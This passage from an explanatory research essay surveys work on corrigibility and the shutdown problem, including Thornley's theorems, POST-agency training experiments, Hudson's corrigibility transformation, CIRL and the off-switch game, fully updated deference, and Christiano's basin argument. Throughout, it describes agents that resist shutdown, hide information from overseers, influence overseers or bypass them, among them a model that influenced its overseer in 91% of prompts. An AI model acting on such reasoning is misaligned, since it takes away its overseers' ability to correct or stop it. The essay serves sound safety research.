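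Turner says he has shown this only for one environment. A commenter added that the proof applies to utility functions that score the final state, not to those that score everything the agent did along the way. The proof is therefore a good argument against trying to get corrigibility from a ranking of final states, but not against designs such as Byrnes's, in which the agent cares about humans staying in control throughout.

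### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves results for a wider class of agents, including some that don't maximise expected utility. The agent in his first theorem can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects only these chances, and not what happens after a press or without one. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

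- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It predicts what it will do or get at the next step and uses this prediction to evaluate its present actions.
- If it prefers one lottery to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the one it prefers, and the reverse also holds.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between lotteries that it is indifferent between.
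- It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere with the button.

The theorem shows that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The proof mostly consists of comparing chances. In the example, trying to prevent a press raises the chance of staying on from 50% to 90%, and by the last assumption the agent gives no weight to the attempt itself.

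This conclusion doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such agents are rare if preferences are complete. He imagines an agent that always prefers discovering more facts to fewer. It can discover zero to five facts before shutdown, which can come early or late, so there are 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome. If the agent has complete and transitive preferences that don't depend on the other options, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has some reason to influence the button.

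The third theorem shows that the time and resources usually needed to interfere with a button aren't enough to deter an agent with any patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover four facts today and six tomorrow than five today and four tomorrow. Suppose it would also rather discover five today and four tomorrow than five today and then shut down. By transitivity, it prefers discovering four today and six tomorrow to discovering five today and then shutting down. It is therefore willing to give up a fact today to stay on tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

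Thornley doubts that developers could ever be confident they had broken the sixth assumption by training agents to dislike interfering with the button, even though this assumption looks like the easiest one to break. "Interfering with the button" is a complex idea that includes threats, persuasion and hidden copies of the agent as well as physical tampering, and the dislike would have to be strong and general enough to cover them all. Training for intent also requires agents to learn a complex idea strongly and generally enough, so it faces the same difficulty.

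### Agents that care about being asked

Thorstad argues that the theorem overlooks what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers eating it to leaving it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it and does. Thorstad thinks an artificial agent could similarly prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once asked.

He gives two reasons why a request might change the agent's preference. First, the request carries information. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it should conclude that carrying on may lead to something terrible, and most agents that care about the consequences would then rather stop. The off-switch game, a model of an agent that is uncertain about human goals, uses the same reasoning. Second, an agent may care about respecting what people want. It would then see a difference between ignoring a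 request and honouring it, even if everything else turned out the same, and so violate Thornley's sixth assumption.

Defenders of the theorem could reply that advanced agents will be badly confused about human preferences or won't care about them. Thorstad answers that this claim is much stronger than Thornley's claim that developers may fail to build agents that always do what we want. A disobedient dog, for example, still won't eat its owner. This seems right, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that capable models will resist shutdown, because that also depends on what they care about.

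A better reply is that the agent may act before anyone asks. In Thorstad's version of the model, the agent chooses what to do about the button only after people have decided whether to make a request. The off-switch objection to Byrnes's design therefore applies too, since an agent that would stop once asked could still have a reason to hide whatever would prompt the request. Similarly, a dog that drops things on command can learn to eat them out of sight. Thorstad's own statement of the problem requires agents not to prevent requests, so he would need the agent's concern for human preferences to keep it from hiding things as well. That may well be achievable, but it depends on how far the concern generalises.

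### Preferences between lives of equal length

Thornley's own solution gives up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) presents it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the agent's whole life up to shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

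Suppose an agent with these preferences wants paperclips. If it will live two days either way, it prefers three paperclips to two. But it has no preference between a one-day life with one paperclip and a two-day life with three, or even three hundred. No utility function can represent these preferences, for the same reason that none could represent those of the agent with a preferential gap between plane tickets.

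Thornley argues that such an agent would decide at random whether to resist shutdown only if each action led to a life of known length. In the real world, an agent can't be certain when it will shut down, whatever it does. A competent agent therefore gives every possible length some probability under each option, and it can have preferences between such options.

Thornley then assumes that competent agents won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between them. Someone who spins a wheel for a free ice cream and doesn't mind which flavour comes up won't bribe the seller to favour pistachio. Since the agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, it won't give anything up to make a longer life more likely. He calls this property Neutrality.

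His example is an agent that could resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting would, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it always allows shutdown.

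Often neither option is better at every length. For these cases, Thornley derives a stronger property from some further conditions. The agent adds up its expected utility at each possible length and chooses the option with the highest total. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. Unlike a utility maximiser, the agent doesn't weight these numbers by the chances of early and late shutdown. It behaves like a utility maximiser that is certain it can't influence when it will shut down. Its preferences between whole lives are incomplete, but Thornley notes that its preferences between the uncertain options it meets in deployment are complete.

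The guarantee that the agent never resists shutdown applies only if resisting makes the agent worse off. More precisely, for every way to resist, there must be a way to allow shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more. This condition probably holds for most elaborate schemes, such as the agent copying itself to another server. It might not hold for the flight-booking agent that controls the message system, if holding back a cancellation also saved it some work.

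*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) raises a different problem, that very unlikely events can dominate the agent's decisions. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an agent will shut down tonight. One plan is worth 10 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it doesn't, and another is worth 0 if it shuts down and 11 if it doesn't. A utility maximiser values the plans at 9.9 and 0.11 and chooses the first. An agent that adds up the values at each length with equal weight compares 10 with 11 and chooses the second. Developers could reduce the problem by giving unlikely lengths less weight, but fixed weights would suit an agent poorly if its real chance of shutdown varied a lot from one task to the next.

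### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether these preferences carry over to new environments. Their agents move around small grids and collect coins of different values. Each grid has a set number of steps before shutdown and a button that delays it. A typical grid might have a coin worth 2 that the agent can reach in time and a coin worth 4 that it can reach only by pressing the button. With ordinary training, the agent learns to press the button every time.

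To prevent this, the researchers put the agent in the same grid many times in a row and reduce its reward if it keeps choosing the same length. The reward for a coin is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has chosen this time, and k is how many lengths are available. The coin's value is c, and m is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The discount λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

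Suppose there are two lengths and λ is 0.9. In the first run, the exponent is 0, so the reward is c/m. If the agent chooses the same length in the second run, a is 1 and the exponent is 1 − ½ = ½, which multiplies the reward by about 0.95. If it switches, a is 0 and the exponent is −½, which multiplies the reward by about 1.05.

The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't remember its earlier runs. If it collects everything available, always choosing the same length earns about 1.95 over two runs, while choosing at random earns about 2.00 on average. It therefore learns to choose at random between lengths. Because the formula divides c by m, the agent also learns to collect as much as it can in the time it has chosen.

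Cullen and colleagues used 976 grids for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. They separated the designs before adding rotated and reflected copies, so no test grid was a variant of a training grid. They trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the task. Each prompt described two coins and a button and offered five courses of action. The 1,000 test prompts used higher coin values than the training prompts.

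Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice between lengths, which is 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. The average test scores over five training runs were:

| Agent | Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
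| PPO | New reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | New reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | New reward | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The new preferences clearly carried over to unfamiliar grids, though not perfectly. An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79% of the time would score a neutrality of 0.75. The grid agents with the new reward were less useful than the ordinary ones on the training grids but more useful on the test grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids. In one run over the 1,000 test prompts, the language model pressed the button for the higher coin 436 times and took the lower coin without pressing it 564 times.

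These tasks are very different from real deployment. The largest grids are five squares wide, and the agent can see exactly how many steps remain. The language model's prompts state what each choice will achieve. Nobody asks the agents to stop, and the only work a shutdown would interrupt is collecting a coin.

In a further test, Cullen and colleagues gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer offered a higher expected reward overall but reduced oversight, while the alternative offered more reward at each length and kept the oversight. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the model trained with the new reward. This is a large reduction, but Thornley's theory predicts that a neutral agent would never influence the overseer, because the alternative is better at every length.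 A rate close to half suggests that the model was still choosing at random, as it had learned to do in training. The researchers plan to test whether agents like these become neutral under uncertainty, the property that Thornley's argument needs.

Thornley's proposal has an advantage over training for intent because a program can record the length of a run exactly, so the grader rarely misjudges whether the agent varied it. The condition is also simple, which might help it generalise. But Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to meet it robustly could be as hard as aligning the agent, which would make it a poor backstop. They plan to compare how well it generalises with how well other conditions do.

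### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse than they could. With coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, which is 49 less than the ordinary agent. This loss has no upper limit, although an agent equally likely to choose either of two lengths of time still gets at least half of what it could have had on average. The usefulness score leaves out this loss because it compares the agent's result only with what was possible in the length of time it chose.

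He compares the agent to someone who refuses to pay tax, reasoning that they would be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button gives it time to collect more coins. Thornley considers a similar comparison and replies that the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards. The tax-dodger prefers paying and staying free to going to jail with the money, but the neutral agent has no such preference for the longer life.

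This reply defends the agent's rationality but doesn't help a user who wants the coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that always maximised coins would prefer longer lives, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense in uncertain environments, because there they act like utility maximisers that can't affect their own survival. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested this argument.

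Thorstad is right about the grids, where staying on longer is the only way to get the better coin. In deployment, the size of the loss would depend on how often an agent needs to protect its own operation to do its job. A neutral delivery robot would give up nothing to avoid an accident that only ended its run early, though it would still try to avoid damage that left it running badly. Thorstad also argues, more broadly, that developers should establish how serious shutdown resistance is before they accept such losses.

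### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson proposes a way to make a goal corrigible without this loss. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, at no cost. Training then rewards each action according to

reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

where Q is how well the original goal would do, in the long run, if the agent took this action and refused all updates. The bonus δ is a small positive number. The agent is also myopic, which means that it cares only about the reward for its current action. Like Christiano's approval-directed agent, it can still carry out long plans, in this case because Q takes the future into account.

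Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing a task, and its operator is about to ask it to stop. It could unplug the off-switch at a cost of 1 point. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, stop if asked | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, stop if asked | 9 | 9.1 |

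Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing to stop. Unplugging the switch is wasted effort, because the agent loses nothing by refusing. After the transformation, the agent still prefers doing its task to unplugging the switch, but its final choice shifts towards stopping. Until someone asks for an update, it acts exactly as it would have under the original goal.

Like utility indifference, the method bases the agent's reward on what it would have achieved without a shutdown. But Hudson's agent doesn't build the arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, because it calculates its score as if it would refuse the shutdown. Tails is therefore worth nothing whether or not the arm presses the button.

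Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original, under several assumptions. The original goal must not value avoiding updates for its own sake. The environment must respond to the agent the same way whatever the agent's goal is, apart from the chance that an update takes effect. Developers must also set up official channels for updates and a way for the agent to refuse them freely. Disrupting those channels must have some downside for the agent, because the transformed goal doesn't discourage ways of preventing an update that have none.

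The basic method doesn't stop the agent from creating other agents that resist correction. Hudson's extension lets an agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates and penalises it for creating incorrigible ones. This requires developers to identify the actions that create such agents, which Hudson concedes may be difficult in practice.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a goal could disable two kinds of tile that might shut it down, one official and one not. The intended behaviour was to disable only the unofficial kind. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, although giving agents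 a large reward for accepting updates also worked well. A later conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) also reports corrigible behaviour in language models, but the researchers applied the method to those models through the prompt.

The proof concerns an agent that already has the transformed goal, so developers would still have to train a model to have it. Hudson expects this to be fairly easy, because training rewards accepting updates at every action and the pattern is simple enough to learn early. But if a model learned the original goal instead, developers would have given it a way to refuse correction without penalty.

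## Agents that treat the goal as uncertain

A goal-directed agent might also accept shutdown because it doesn't know exactly what its goal is. In this proposal the agent still maximises utility, but the utility is the human's, and the agent has to learn what the human wants. An order to stop is then evidence about its goal. Thorstad uses similar reasoning against Thornley's theorem when he argues that a request can change an agent's preferences. Much of the work on this proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues.

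### A game with one reward and two players

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with giving a robot such an algorithm. A robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want them to have coffee. And someone who makes a cup efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is.

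Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot. It has the following parts:

- a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions
- a reward function R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a and b are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants
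- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before the game begins
- a discount factor for later rewards

The human and the robot both know the prior over θ, but only the human observes θ. They receive the same reward, so the robot does well only when the human does. In Christiano's terms, the robot aims *de dicto* to do what the human wants, and its beliefs about what that is can change.

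θ itself stays the same throughout the game. If the conference moves to Paris, the state of the world changes but the traveller's wish to attend doesn't, so the model handles the case easily. It handles a traveller who loses interest in conferences less well.

An example shows why the human should teach the robot. The human can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that θ was above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead made one of each, worth 1, a robot that understood this as a lesson would make 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching therefore reduces the value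 of the human's items by 0.04 and increases the value of the robot's by 3.2.

Exact solutions are rarely practical. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete, and so probably infeasible for large problems, even in a related model where an assistant helps someone with a hidden goal and actions have predictable effects. Approximate solutions have improved. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies techniques from game-playing AI to a Minecraft-like building task with about 10^400 possible goals, though these still come from a distribution the researchers defined in advance.

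### Treating a written reward as evidence

People also communicate goals by writing reward functions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environment for which they wrote it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well there:

P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V)

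Here V is the true reward that a robot following the written reward would earn on average in the training environment, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot combines this formula with a prior to estimate how likely each possible true reward is.

In the example used to explain inverse reward design, an engineer called Alice wants a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. If Rob takes the function literally, it drives through the lava whenever that is the shortest route. With inverse reward design, Rob treats the written reward as no evidence about lava, because any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's map.

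Uncertainty alone wouldn't keep Rob out of the lava. Suppose crossing saves 2 points of travel, and Rob thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross. The researchers instead had Rob sample several possible reward functions and choose the route with the best worst-case score. Crossing could leave Rob 8 points worse off than going round, so Rob goes round.

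They measured how often Rob's route touched lava. When Rob had a sensor for each type of terrain, inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava and clearly outperformed the literal reading. In a harder version, Rob had no lava sensor and instead received 50 noisy measurements of each square. Results were similar when Alice's reward was a direct function of these measurements. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three types Alice knew about, because some lava then looked like the target.

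Another test resembled CoinRun, where the agent learned one of two goals that fitted its training. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but at test time one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. Rob allowed for both interpretations and went to the target that both sensors recognised.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a pot of gold, so the researchers suggest having it ask the designer. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If Rob considered only weighted sums of the terrain's colour values, perhaps none of those rewards would match what Alice wanted.

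### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when an agent that is uncertain about its goal would let a human stop it. The agent can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the flight-booking agent is considering a non-refundable ticket. It thinks the purchase is worth +10 to the traveller with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Its options are worth:

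- *Buy at once*: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- *Switch off*: 0
- *Defer to a traveller who always chooses correctly*: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the traveller blocks only the bad purchases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse by deferring to a human who chooses correctly, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the act could be either good or bad.

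Now raise the probability of a good purchase to 0.95. Buying is worth 8.5 and deferring to a perfect traveller 9.5, so deferring still wins, but by much less. If the traveller makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the purchase is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.05 × e × (−20) = 9.5 − 10.5e

This falls below 8.5 once e exceeds 1/10.5, or about 9.5%, and the agent then buys the ticket without asking. With the original probability of 0.6, the traveller could be wrong up to about 43% of the time before the agent did better by switching off than by deferring.

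| Option | Good with probability 0.6 | Good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect traveller | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a traveller who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 |

An agent is sometimes right to bypass the human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also show that designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, an agent keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

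Even a perfectly rational human may not get the final say if the agent has information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while code for version 2.0 is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

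If the assistant always asks and can't describe the code, the human should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. Bypassing the human serves the human's interests in these examples, but only because the assistant has the correct payoffs and probabilities.

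### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. Suppose the purchase is good with probability 0.6 and the traveller errs 10% of the time. Deferring to the traveller has an expected value of 4.6. If the agent could ignore the traveller for now, read their old messages until it knew what they wanted and then decide, the expected value would be 6.

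The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this into a general objection, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. A compromise between the other two would score 50 whichever is right. If the AI shuts down, the humans will pursue the right one less skillfully than the AI could but still score 70, so shutting down looks better than compromising.

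But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study the humans until it has learned all it can, and then pursue the function it has settled on, for a score of perhaps 95. Once it has fully updated on the evidence, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that expects to reach this point has a reason to resist shutdown now. If its final conclusion is wrong, it will defend that conclusion just as an agent with a fixed objective would.

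Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that human behaviour can't reveal the right function. That would undermine the case for deference, which relies on humans acting differently depending on which function is right.

Russell replied to Yudkowsky in an exchange that Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that an AI should start from a weak prior that rules out very little and move gradually towards the right answer, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. He said it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. If the prior left out the true goal but included one that gave people 99.9% of what they wanted, he thought the result would probably still be much better than they could achieve alone.

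Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't need to be certain to stop learning. It stops when more evidence isn't worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write.

Russell also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an act in the off-switch game. An agent would announce it and let the human object, unless observing was certain to be harmless, in which case there would be no problem. This is a good reply if the human never objects wrongly. But if the agent expects mistaken objections, the earlier calculation applies again, and the agent may prefer to observe without asking. Observation that looks harmless to the agent could also lead it to a harmful conclusion if its prior is wrong.

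Alexander thought the dispute depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct, which seems right. Yudkowsky's objection shows that uncertainty can't protect against a faulty learning rule. It doesn't show that uncertainty is useless, since an AI that learned the right goal would do no harm if it stopped deferring.

### Errors in the agent's model

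*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples of errors that the human can't correct. In one game, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. A faulty robot believes that the risky act is worth 2 or 54, so it takes the risk whatever the human says and whatever it learns about θ.

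When θ is 1, the faulty robot loses the human 50. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5. The human can never earn more than 2 in a game, so no strategy makes the average positive. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the formula, which contains the error, so it expects to do better by carrying on.

If the designers program the robot to obey shutdown orders regardless of its beliefs, the human can order the safe act and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the robot can take a route that avoids the point where the human can stop it. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly, in a system that has no incentive to remove or bypass it.

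Russell and his co-authors accept that wrong models are dangerous. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot that infers preferences using an accurate model does at least as well as one that follows every order. It does better if the human makes mistakes, but only by sometimes disobeying. The paper also finds that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant extras. The paper recommends giving robots the richer model and making errors lean towards obedience.

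They also suggest ways for a robot to detect that its model is bad. In one, as Carey describes it, the robot follows orders for a trial period and keeps following them if its model has predicted them badly. Carey objects that this check depends on other parts of the robot working. If a robot can't tell a particular good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one, it would seem to predict the human perfectly, pass the check and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

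*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an agent might not defer even without a programming error. One reason is that it might not value learning. The proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent can rationally refuse information that might mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation for real computers in general, so a sensible agent would allow for mistakes in its own reasoning.

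His second reason is that people send misleading signals. They misspeak, lie and deceive themselves about what they want. In his example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. The assistant stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%.

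Neth also distinguishes listening to a person from deferring to them. Suppose the traveller errs 10% of the time and the ticket has a 95% chance of being good. If the traveller says no, that chance falls to about 68%, and buying the ticket still has a small positive expected value. An agent free to choose after hearing the answer would buy it anyway.

Whether an agent defers depends on its prior. Neth thinks a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward, which would defeat the purpose of making the agent uncertain. Russell argues that writing a rule for learning preferences is easier than writing down the preferences, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is far easier than working out the root of a trillion-digit number in one's head. Even Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule is almost certainly simpler than the preferences. So Neth is probably too pessimistic,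 but nobody has yet shown that they have such a rule.

### What uncertainty buys in a new environment

Uncertainty about the goal gives an agent a reason to be careful where its training provides no guidance, as Rob is with lava, and to ask before doing something it might regret. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that deference in the off-switch game requires calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are sufficiently rational. An agent's uncertainty is calibrated if the acts it considers 60% likely to be good are good about 60% of the time. Both conditions could hold in training, and either could fail elsewhere.

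Too much confidence about the goal can reduce an agent's payoff far more than too much trust in the human. Suppose tickets were good 95% of the time in training but are good only 60% of the time in the new environment, and travellers err 10% of the time in both. An agent that keeps its old estimate buys without asking and averages −2, when deferring would have earned 4.6. Now suppose the agent has the right estimate of 95% but wrongly believes that travellers never err. It defers and averages 8.45, only 0.05 less than it would have earned by buying at once. This example supports Milli and colleagues' advice to lean towards obedience.

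Developers can't safely make an agent believe that people never err, though. Neth notes that such an agent would be bad at tasks that require an accurate understanding of people. Skalse and Abate (2022) warn in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than the models of human behaviour that researchers normally use assume, so inferences from those models may be wrong.

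It is also hard to make a language model uncertain about its goal in the first place. In CIRL, designers write down the prior and the set of possible goals. Alexander points out that the usual way of training neural networks has no obvious place for either. Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning rather than of AI in general, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that designers can program directly. Until then, a language model's uncertainty about what its user wants has to come from training, like the rest of its behaviour. A model that learned to ask about ambiguous flight bookings might not recognise an ambiguous request in an unfamiliar environment.

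## Whether a nearly corrigible agent corrects itself

Training rarely gives a model exactly the disposition its developers intended. This would matter less if a model that came close helped them correct its remaining faults. Christiano argues that it would help, so developers need only make a model roughly corrigible. His critics think a model could come very close and still keep its faults, or even protect them from correction.

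### The broad basin

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly than the 2015 paper of the same name. A corrigible AI in his sense helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of their resources. His argument has three steps:

1. An agent that serves its overseer's short-term preferences will be corrigible, because the overseer wants it to be.
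2. A sufficiently corrigible agent helps to repair its own faults and builds successors that are better than itself.
3. Developers therefore don't have to hit an exact target. They only have to land in a broad region from which the agent moves towards what they want.

Christiano calls this region a basin of attraction. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and the bowl is the marble's basin.

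The first step relies on act-based agents, which choose each act by what the overseer would want done now. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it off, so its designers don't need to balance its incentives as they do in utility indifference. Christiano thinks even a crude model of human preferences is enough to predict that people who press an off button want the machine to stop, and that they don't want it to lie to them. He expects these predictions to become more reliable as agents become more capable.

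Christiano contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals that it shares with its overseer. If their goals differ even slightly, the agent and the overseer become adversaries. He sees the same weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning when the agent's way of inferring human values is slightly wrong.

Hudson points out that a partly learned goal often gives an agent a reason to avoid further updates. An agent that designs a successor will usually pass on its own preferences, including any mistakes in them. A corrigible agent would rather build a successor that shares the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

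Christiano admits that some small changes to a mind would still knock it out of the basin. His discussion mostly applies to inputs like those in training, and he says that learned corrigibility doesn't on its own protect against failures on other inputs. He looks instead to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. He later added that his research plan didn't rely on a model that was corrigible in one situation staying corrigible in a new one.

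Given these caveats, the argument gives little reason to expect a model's corrigibility to carry over to a new environment. If it does carry over, the model should help its developers find whatever else has gone wrong there.

### Learning what the overseer wants

The first step assumes that training can produce an agent that understands the overseer's short-term preferences well enough. Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) stresses that training must be able to find a model of those preferences that includes accepting correction. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's plans, doubted that an agent could learn this safely.

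Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) discusses amplification, a training scheme in which a human overseer breaks a hard task into smaller ones, copies of the current AI do them, and the next AI learns to reproduce the combined result. Keeping the tasks small protects the overseer from inputs that might confuse or manipulate them, but it also prevents them from using some of their knowledge. A translator, for example, knows far more about a language than they could write down, and can use that knowledge only on whole sentences. Wei Dai thinks that being helpful while leaving the user in control draws on similar knowledge, so using small tasks would produce an AI that takes requests too literally, but using large ones might corrupt the human whose judgement the AI is learning.

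Christiano replied that many of the resulting mistakes would be failures of competence. In Wei Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano doesn't count this as incorrigible, but he would if the AI hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. He thinks a competent agent could easily avoid the mistake, and that an agent that made it would still be inside the basin.

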